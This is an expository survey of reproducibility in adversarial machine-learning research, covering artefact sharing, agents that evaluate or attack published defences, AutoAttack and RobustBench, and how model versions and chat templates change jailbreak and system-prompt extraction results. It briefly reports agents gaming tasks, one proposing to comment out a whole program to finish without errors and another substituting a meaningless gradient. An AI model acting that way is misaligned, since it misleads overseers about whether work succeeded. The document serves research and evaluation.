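Releasing only part of a paper's materials still helps. If authors cannot share a dataset, USENIX expects them to publish the rest, such as the source code. Others can then look for mistakes and run the method on their own data, though they cannot confirm the published figure. A small sample of the data is less useful. Olszewski and colleagues found that samples helped them understand a dataset but not reproduce the results.

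Controlled access is another compromise. USENIX lets authors give artefacts in confidence to reviewers, who can check the claim before publication, but nobody else can later try a stronger attack on the same model. Olszewski and colleagues had to leave two 2022 papers out of their check of the committee's badges because the papers' sensitive user data had been shared only with the committee.

Access on request tends to fail. In the 2023 study, some requests had gone unanswered for months, and in the 2025 study one contact address no longer existed. An archive that vetted requests itself would probably last longer than an arrangement that depends on one author's email account.

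### Automated assessment of artefacts

Testing artefacts takes many people. The EuroSys conference needed 98 committee members in 2025 because each member usually handles only one to three artefacts, according to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Several teams have therefore tried to automate the work with language models.

*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-stage system on papers from the 2023 study. First, a small language model reads the paper and the instructions and predicts whether the code will run. Then an agent, a language model that can issue commands and react to their output, tries to install and run the code in an isolated environment.

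The combined system agreed with the human verdict for 72.2% of 126 papers. A program that always output "does not run" would have agreed for 73.8%, the share of artefacts that did not run. The system set up 9 of the 33 artefacts that humans had run.

The first stage was meant to save effort by discarding hopeless cases, but the published percentages imply that it discarded only 6 of 130 papers, and that 3 of those 6 had working code.

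The system also reported running 11 artefacts that the human testers had labelled as not running. Some of these may be real successes, because the testers labelled code as running only if it ran from its instructions without further repairs. Others may be false. During development, the agent once proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would finish without errors. Heye and colleagues changed the agent's instructions to prevent this.

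Wu and colleagues guard against such tricks with a detailed scoring guide. Only output the reviewer generated counts as evidence that an artefact functions, and an artefact cannot earn the badge for functioning if the reviewer had to change its algorithm or experiment. Their agent gave exactly the same badge as human judges for 70.6% of 60 software engineering artefacts, averaged over three runs. The guide also raised the agreement of three general coding agents by 10.6 to 28.3 percentage points compared with the official badge policy.

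Human reviewers also disagree with each other. When two of the researchers applied a draft of the guide to 24 other artefacts, they chose the same badge for only 54.2% of them. They reached full agreement after clarifying the rules and reviewing the same artefacts again. Some of the disagreement between agents and people may therefore come from vague rules.

Both studies probably understate what is now possible. Heye and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, both far weaker than current agents.

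### Agents that attack published defences

Getting the code to run is only the first step in testing a defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the whole task by giving them a defence's code and requiring them to produce altered images that fool the defence.

To build the benchmark, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences against adversarial examples, all with public code. Only 46 papers (22%) had code that ran after a few hours of work, which gave 51 implementations. The rest usually failed because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. This suggests that the one-hour limit in the 2023 study was not the main reason so many artefacts failed, although the two samples differ.

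An agent counted as breaking a defence if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half of what it was on ordinary images. The agent had to complete four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 implementations got through each step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study.

| Step | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image and get its predictions | 31 |
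| Make the model differentiable, so that the attack can use gradients | 22 |
| Run a working single-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Extend it to a working attack with many small steps (PGD) | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened before the agent had got predictions in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

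The benchmark also includes 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real implementations, while the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. A combination of the strongest agents broke 87% and 37%. The newer model improved mainly on the real implementations, so messy code can make a defence look stronger than it is in automated tests.

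A success in this benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because the team may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences. The results are also out of date, because all the agents used models from 2025 or earlier. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

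When a reproduction gives a different number, the difference is most informative if researchers can find its cause. Two reproductions of work on Tree-Ring, a watermark for AI-generated images, show how to find it.

Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture step by step. To check a picture, a detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings.

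*Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) describes an earlier reproduction by Hwang and colleagues, who tested whether the Tree-Ring watermark survives changes to the picture. Their results closely matched the original paper's for unaltered pictures. After rotation, however, the detector's AUC was 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.935 in the original paper.

Because the unaltered pictures matched, the basic set-up was probably right and the problem had to involve rotation. Hwang and colleagues found that rotating a picture does not rotate the underlying noise in the same way, so the rings no longer have the form the detector checks for. The detector still failed when they changed the model version, the position of the pattern and the sampling method. The mismatch in the noise explains this failure, but does not by itself explain how the original experiment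 produced such a high score.

Tamim and colleagues reproduced a forgery attack, which makes the detector accept a picture that the watermarked model never produced. They used the original code, but their graphics processors had much less memory, so they ran the image generator at half precision, with 16 bits per number instead of 32. The pictures still looked normal, but the detector returned invalid values.

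Because the pictures were normal, they knew generation still worked and examined the detection steps. The component that converts between pictures and the model's internal representation produced numbers too large for half precision. The standard software library automatically switches this component to full precision, but the released code bypassed the switch by calling the component directly. After fixing this, they ran the detector on one picture at both precisions and got identical results.

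The repaired system accepted all six genuine watermarked pictures, none of the six unmarked ones and five of the six forgeries. This confirms that the attack can work, but six attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%, and all the trials used the same watermark key.

Tamim and colleagues also found an error in their own checks. A file left over from an earlier session indicated that the right software versions were installed when they were not. They noticed only because they had recorded the actual versions at the start of each run. One public model they needed had disappeared from its original site, so they used a copy hosted elsewhere.

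### Working code can contain the original error

Rerunning a paper's code also repeats any mistake in it. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a gradient-based attack. The attack runs without an error message, barely changes the images, and leaves the model with 50% accuracy, both in the paper and in any reproduction. An attack that worked around the rounding might reduce accuracy to almost nothing.

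When an agent in *AutoAdvExBench* reached a step that had no usable gradient, it wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the pixel values. The attack then ran, but in a useless direction. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues, problems with gradients are the most common reason for incorrect robustness claims, and later analysis has shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective.

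A tester can look for such errors with the four steps in *AutoAdvExBench*. The steps are to check that the defended model gives the right predictions, that its gradients point towards inputs it misclassifies, that a single-step attack lowers accuracy, and that more steps lower it further. If neither attack lowers accuracy much, the tester should suspect that the attack is faulty before crediting the defence.

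Heye and colleagues also trained a system to read papers and recognise common flaws in study design, such as testing only in a laboratory. It was at least 90% accurate for seven kinds of flaw, but they had only 30 labelled papers. Because the system reads only the paper, it cannot find mistakes that exist only in the code.

Olszewski and colleagues did not check whether the code they ran was correct, so some of the 59 results they reproduced may still be wrong.

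## Standard attacks and leaderboards for image classifiers

When each team designs its own attack, teams can make different mistakes, and readers cannot compare their results. Researchers who study image classifiers have developed a standard attack, AutoAttack, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench. Both have exposed many inflated claims, but some defences withstand the standard attack and fail only against one designed for them.

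### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, and brightening one pixel raises the model's loss until the change reaches 3 levels, then lowers it. FGSM takes a single step to 8 and misses the peak. PGD takes many steps of 2 levels, moving to 2, then 4, then back to 2 because the gradient has changed direction, so it stays near the peak. A model with a loss of this shape can withstand FGSM and still fail against PGD.

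More steps don't necessarily make PGD stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, except when the steps were very small, and those didn't end with better results. The choice of loss mattered more. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most successful version of PGD with a fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered this to 54.0%, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.5%.

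Cross-entropy works badly as an attack loss when a model is extremely confident. A classifier gives each class *i* a score *z*<sub>i</sub>, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose three classes have logits of 300, 100 and 50, and the first class is correct. The computer rounds the first probability to 1 and the others to 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by 100 gives 3, 1 and 0.5, which keeps the prediction the same but lowers the first probability to 0.82 and makes the gradient usable.

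Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% ordinary accuracy. A many-step attack using cross-entropy only reduced this to 79.7%, which would suggest an almost perfect defence, but other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model still has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't help an attack find them. Rounding the input, as in the earlier example, also masks gradients. Defences with random components do so in another way, by changing the gradient each time the model runs.

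### The thirteen-defence study

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated defences from the machine learning conference ICLR and argued that masked gradients had given a false sense of security. They introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for defences that contain a step without a useful gradient. The attack runs the real defence to get a prediction, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. For defences that use randomness, attackers can average the gradient over many runs.

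The share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and defeated every one. Most added no robustness at all, since the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. The defences' authors acknowledged in twelve cases that the attacks worked, and did not reply in the other.

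One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so an attacker can learn little about nearby points from the gradient at one point. The designers intended this to stop gradient-based attacks, but making adversarial examples harder to find does not remove them.

The original evaluations included adaptive attacks but missed these weaknesses. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others used a loss that does not track the attack's success, so even maximising it perfectly could leave the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were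 less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used during training was too weak.

All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied failed, but they were picked to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues did report every defence they had initially chosen, so they did not select cases by outcome. The study shows that an adaptive attack in a paper, even a peer-reviewed one, is weak evidence that a defence is robust unless the attack is well designed.

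### AutoAttack step by step

Croce and Hein wanted a test that required no tuning by the defence's authors. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

1. APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It makes one run of 100 steps and accepts any wrong label.
2. Targeted APGD uses a different loss and tries to push the image into each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with 100 steps per class.
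3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image into each of the same nine classes. It succeeds if that change is within the limit.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's output scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 steps, it halves the step size if either fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not reduced there. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. This schedule lets the attack explore the permitted range before refining the best result.

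The second attack's loss is called the difference of logits ratio. In its basic, untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 300, 100 and 50, the loss is −200/250, or −0.8. For 3, 1 and 0.5 it is −2/2.5, which is also −0.8. A model therefore cannot weaken this attack just by making all its logits larger.

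Croce and Hein used the same AutoAttack settings for all the datasets and non-random models they tested. An author who runs AutoAttack cannot accidentally choose a bad step size, or try several settings and report the one that makes the defence look best.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model labels it correctly at the start and all four attacks fail. To save time, each attack runs only on correctly labelled images that no earlier attack has succeeded on. For example, if a model mislabels one of ten images before any attack, its ordinary accuracy is 90%, and the first attack runs on the other nine.

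| Attack, in order | Images it can fool | Accuracy under this attack alone | Images left to attack | Images surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| Targeted APGD | 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 6 | 5 |
| Targeted FAB | 3, 4 | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Square Attack | 5 | 80% | 5 | 4 |

If a classifier is tested with four attacks on ten images and still classifies four of the images correctly under every attack, its robust accuracy is 40%. The strongest attack alone could give 60%, and the average over the four attacks could be 67.5%. Both figures overstate accuracy against a real attacker, who can try all four attacks on each image and needs only one to work. Even 40% is an upper bound, since a fifth attack might fool one of the remaining four images.

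### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 non-random models from recent papers, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. For that model, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. The median drop in the main results was about 4 points, so most papers had overstated robustness modestly, but accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8.

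These are the results for five CIFAR-10 models, with a limit of about 8/255:

| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 58% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
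| Model with very large logits | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Targeted APGD alone would have been enough for the three adversarially trained models at the top. The results for the other two models show why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, did better than all the other attacks.

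The comparison is imperfect because some published figures covered only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein retrained some models from released code when they could not get the weights. A retrained copy may be less robust than the original, but this is unlikely to explain drops of 30 points. Several authors did not reply or could not provide a model or code, so the worst defences may be missing from the results.

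Testing randomised defences required a modified version of AutoAttack that averaged 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein ran nine such tests and found lower robustness than originally reported in all of them, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of the AutoAttack results, sets one limit for each dataset and type of change. Attacks may change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a ranking for changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. Separate rankings cover ordinary image corruptions such as fog, where the score is an average because no attacker chooses the worst case.

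Researchers who submit a defence to the leaderboard need a public paper and must share the model's weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Submitters may choose not to release the weights publicly, in which case the leaderboard shows the score but other researchers cannot download the model. A model can also be listed temporarily without shared weights, marked as unverified. Most listed models are public and can be loaded with two lines of code.

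RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round the input;
- models with random components, whose predictions can change from one run to the next;
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, which makes gradients very expensive to compute.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds usually make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack tests them reliably. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. An excellent randomised defence could be excluded, so the top-ranked defences are only the best of those that AutoAttack can test.

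The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, and anyone can submit a tailored attack. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. An attack with less information should not do better than attacks with access to the whole model, so this suggests masked gradients. In the ten-image example, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 50% to 40% and would have triggered the warning. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the k-winners-take-all model, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once.

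In May 2026, the downloadable CIFAR-10 list from Croce and colleagues had 75 defended models for the 8/255 limit. The best had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. TRADES, from 2019, had a robust accuracy of 53.08%, and an undefended model had 0%. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy was 59.68%, compared with 29.22% for a model from 2019. The top CIFAR-10 model also used a much bigger network and 300 million extra synthetic images, so its rank is weak evidence of how good its training algorithm is. The newest papers on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024, so it may be missing later progress.

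Small differences in rank mean very little. The top two ImageNet models are 0.12 percentage points apart, which is six images if the test uses 5,000, as in Croce and colleagues' evaluation command.

### A uniform platform with faulty attacks

A shared platform's evaluations are only as reliable as its attacks. DEEPSEC, which Ling and colleagues presented at IEEE S&P in 2019, re-implemented many attacks and defences in one system to compare them on equal terms. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a serious flaw in each.

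On handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC reported 82.4% for PGD, although earlier work had reported 100%. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough variation to make many of the published differences between attacks meaningless. DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training mixed in ordinary images, used too small a network and stopped after 20 passes over the data instead of 83. It then appeared to be worse than a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

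DEEPSEC's experimental design was a bigger problem than its code. DEEPSEC generated adversarial images against an undefended model and then tested each defended model on those same images. This measures how well attacks transfer between models, but DEEPSEC presented it as a white-box test. Attacks built against each defended model would probably have been much more successful.

DEEPSEC also averaged results over attacks and threat models, so a defence could score well by stopping many weak attacks even if it failed completely against a strong one. Carlini points out that the defence with the best average on CIFAR-10 was less robust than PGD adversarial training in direct tests.

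The choice of denominator could also reverse a comparison. DEEPSEC reported success rates against PGD adversarial training of 39% for a single-step attack and 16.3% for its many-step version. But it tested only images that had already fooled the undefended model, 134 for the single-step attack and 1,000 for the many-step version. The many-step version therefore fooled more images, 163 compared with about 52.

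Uniform code can make errors more harmful, because one faulty attack distorts every comparison that uses it. Carlini recommends checking a new implementation against existing ones. Correct public versions of all the attacks in question were available when DEEPSEC came out.

### The defence that failed after a one-line change

In 2024, IEEE S&P accepted Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that some of Sabre's published results were impossible. The Sabre paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The model has to give these squares the same label, so with ten classes of roughly equal size it can be right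 only about 10% of the time.

The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The paper attributed the increase to its filter, which it said improved accuracy by removing noise. Carlini replied that leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the one the paper had used.

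The cause was a mistake in the evaluation code, which used BPDA to replace the filter's gradient with an approximation that misled the attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's technical paper on the case, reports that changing one line of the code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

According to Carlini, the authors replied that the released code was incomplete and published a new version with an extra rounding step that their paper had not described. They said they had left such details out because space was limited and the details were not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the defence needed the step to be secure, the paper should have described it, and if not, the original break was still valid.

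The new version had the opposite mistake. The attack needed BPDA because rounding has no useful gradient, but the code did not use it. Changing one line broke the defence again. The authors later sent a third version with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling a single line.

This account of the exchange comes from the attacker's side, but the impossible figures are in the published paper, and anyone with the code can repeat the one-line change. BPDA had been a standard tool for six years by then. It helps an attack when part of a defence lacks a usable gradient, but it can make the attack fail when the real gradient works, so reporting only that BPDA was used does not show that a test was sound. Running Sabre's released code would have reproduced the false result, but Carlini was able to find the error because he had the code.

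### Testing the attack before trusting the result

Carlini noticed the problem with Sabre because its numbers were impossible, but a weak evaluation can also produce plausible numbers. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed testing an evaluation directly by planting adversarial examples in a slightly modified copy of the model and checking whether the original attack finds them.

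One test of an attack uses altered versions of each test image, some well inside the permitted limit and others exactly at it. The network's last layer is replaced with a new one trained to tell the two groups apart, and the rest of the network stays the same. The original image is in the first group and every version at the limit is in the second, so at least one permitted change is certain to alter the label. The attack passes if it finds such a change for at least 95% of the images. The test also tries random changes, because if those succeed nearly as often, it is too easy to show how strong the attack is.

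Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, a set that partly overlaps Tramèr's. The original evaluations of eleven failed the test. Nobody had previously broken two of those eleven defences. For one of the two, the original attack found a planted example on only 4% of images. The code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence relied on a detector that the original attack had not accounted for, and its robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

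Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved each image away from the model's predicted label instead of from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified model makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test could not reveal this flaw. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

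Failing the test shows that the evidence for a defence's robustness is weak, though the defence itself may still be robust. A pass is also limited evidence, since planted examples may be easier to find than real ones. Four of the improved attacks that broke their defences also failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks on those defences exist. Two of these four came from AutoAttack's components, so a standard attack can disprove a robustness claim and still overestimate the robustness that remains.

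### Standard and tailored attacks

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not a definitive one. But if a leaderboard ranks defences by AutoAttack, authors have a reason to raise that score, which they can do without improving robustness. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a defence that all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack overestimates each by between 0 and 2 percentage points. If the team picks the version with the highest score, even with no intent to cheat, it will pick the one AutoAttack overestimates most and report up to 52%.

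*MeanSparse* (2024) shows how a standard score can mislead. The method takes an adversarially trained network and removes small deviations of its internal features from their averages. Applied to the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, enough for first place, and AutoAttack's automatic warning did not flag it. A tailored attack combining APGD with BPDA then lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's 73.71%, and the modified model now ranks second. Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the method makes the model worse, but the apparent improvement is gone.

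*MeanSparse* reports its own adaptive attack on a much smaller network. Under that attack, robust accuracy was 53.56% and 55.26% at two strengths of the method, compared with 51.56% for the original network. Small and large networks may really differ, but it is equally possible that the adaptive attack was too weak, as with the thirteen defences of 2020.

The leaderboard corrected the ranking because it accepts results from tailored attacks, which RobustBench describes as complementary to AutoAttack. Such corrections depend on someone running such an attack. People have more reason to attack the first-placed model than the fortieth, so lower-ranked scores may be less reliable.

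Croce and colleagues warn that researchers often test new attacks on only two well-known models per dataset, so the attacks can become tuned to those models. On one of these models, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 points. Testing attacks on many models with the same computing budget is more informative. For example, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of steps. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

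AutoAdvExBench applies the same idea to AI agents. The agents broke some published defences on their own, which qualifies the thirteen-defence study's conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Agents have improved a great deal since, so it may become practical to run tailored attacks on every leaderboard entry.

For now, a defence paper needs both AutoAttack and a tailored attack. AutoAttack gives a figure that readers can compare with other papers and catches most of the large errors. A tailored attack, checked with planted examples, tests whether the defence scores well only because of a gap in AutoAttack. A good tailored attack is essential for the kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes, because masked gradients could easily produce a high AutoAttack score.

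## Model versions, settings and scoring in language-model tests

A RobustBench score refers to one set of weights, one limit on pixel changes and one scoring rule. A success rate for an attack on a language model can leave the model version, the test settings and the scoring rule unclear. One model name may cover several versions, testers choose the text that surrounds each request, and somebody has to judge whether each answer counts as a success.

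### How precisely papers identify their models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz et al.) checked 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Of these, 53 (74%) gave too little detail to identify the models, and nine more gave too little detail for some of their models. None of these papers mentioned the problem.

To pass, a paper had to give the model's identifier, snapshot, commit identifier and quantisation level, unless only one version existed at the time. Some of the 53 papers that failed may therefore have left out only a minor detail. Two reviewers rated each paper independently and agreed fairly well on this question (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less, at 0.27, on whether papers drew conclusions about models they had not tested, so the team's count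 of 34 papers with that fault is less certain.

### Snapshots

Evertz and colleagues then measured how much the missing details matter. They put a secret key in each model's system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and told the model never to reveal it. They made about 1,000 attempts to extract the key, using 16 kinds of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the answer, so nobody had to judge whether the text was harmful.

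| Model name | Attack success rate on each snapshot, oldest first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

An attack on "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have had a reported success rate of either 5% or 16%, depending on the snapshot tested. With 1,000 attempts, the standard errors of the two rates are about 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The newer snapshot was more vulnerable, so later testers cannot assume that an update made the model safer. The difference between the two GPT-4 snapshots is much less convincing because it is only slightly larger than its standard error.

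A second experiment used a published hate-speech detector whose paper named its model only as "GPT-4". The detector found 82% of hateful posts with one OpenAI snapshot and 41% with another. The second snapshot was a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI sold under a different name from GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence that vague model names cause problems than that unannounced updates do.

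Public models can change without a new name. In June 2024, Microsoft replaced the weights of Phi-3-mini, a small public model, with a version that did significantly better on benchmarks. Microsoft published results for both versions and recorded the commits, so a tester can specify which version an experiment used.

### Quantisation and repackaged copies

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. A model with 7 billion weights then needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, more than many graphics cards have. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts this to about 3.5 gigabytes but requires rounding every weight to one of 16 levels.

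Other people often make these smaller copies and share them under the original name. Evertz and colleagues tested copies from Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, and from TheBloke, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They used the same attacks and secret key game as before.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
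| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 40.95% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 70.41% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 8.05% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 17.35% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 22.59% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B gave success rates of 15.49% and 58.16%. If a paper states only the model, its size and the quantisation level, readers cannot tell which result to expect.

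Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The unquantised copies were almost equally vulnerable, and the 8-bit copies, which involve less rounding, differed even more than the 4-bit ones. The two sources may have packaged the model with different settings or text around each message. Evertz and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

They suggest that heavily quantised models are more vulnerable. The results for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit this, but Ollama's 2-bit copy of Llama 2 had the lowest rate in the table. Such coarse rounding may have damaged the model enough that it often could not repeat the key, in which case the low rate says little about its security.

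### Chat templates and other settings

A chat model receives a conversation as one piece of text, with special markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The chat template specifies those markers. Models are trained with a particular template, and a small departure from it can change their answers.

In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran one attack, GCG, on one public model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the first 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. Their reference set-up had the template and system message that Meta recommends, a strict filter on the attack text, and 16-bit weights. They then changed one part of this set-up at a time.

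| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77% |
| Default template from Hugging Face's software | 85% |
| Filter from nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues regard every row as a set-up that a researcher might use in good faith, so a paper could report either 47% or 85% for "GCG on Llama 3.1 8B" without fabricating results.

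Some of these differences may be noise. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the table is not enough to show that 8-bit storage made the model safer. The drop from 77% to 47% without the system message is far too large to be noise.

The filter hardly changed the result here, but it affects whether a user could carry out the attack. GCG searches over tokens, and some token sequences can never arise from typed text because the tokenizer would split the same characters differently. An attack that relies on such a sequence falls outside the usual threat model. The nanoGCG filter misses some of these sequences at the boundary between the attack text and the rest of the message.

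A mistake in these details can also make a model look more robust than it is. Llama 2 starts every answer with an invisible space token. In a separate test on 100 requests, Beyer and colleagues found that GCG reached a 91% success rate when the code allowed for this token and 63% when it did not. The code ran normally in both cases and the space did not show up in the printed answers, so only comparing the tokens would have revealed the error.

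### When providers retire a model

Stating the exact snapshot is of limited use once the provider has shut it down. Evertz and colleagues ran their secret key test on ten OpenAI snapshots in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026), eight of the ten were scheduled to shut down by 23 October 2026, including both GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots. A later OpenAI list gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the other two, both versions of GPT-4o.

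Outsiders can therefore no longer check the 4.63% and 16.11% results through OpenAI's standard programming interface, less than a year after *Chasing Shadows* came out. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. It promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the GPT-4o shutdown only three months ahead.

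Model names can be ambiguous even in retirement notices. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that the company's email listed "gpt-4-turbo" but did not say whether the dated snapshot that name points to would also be retired.

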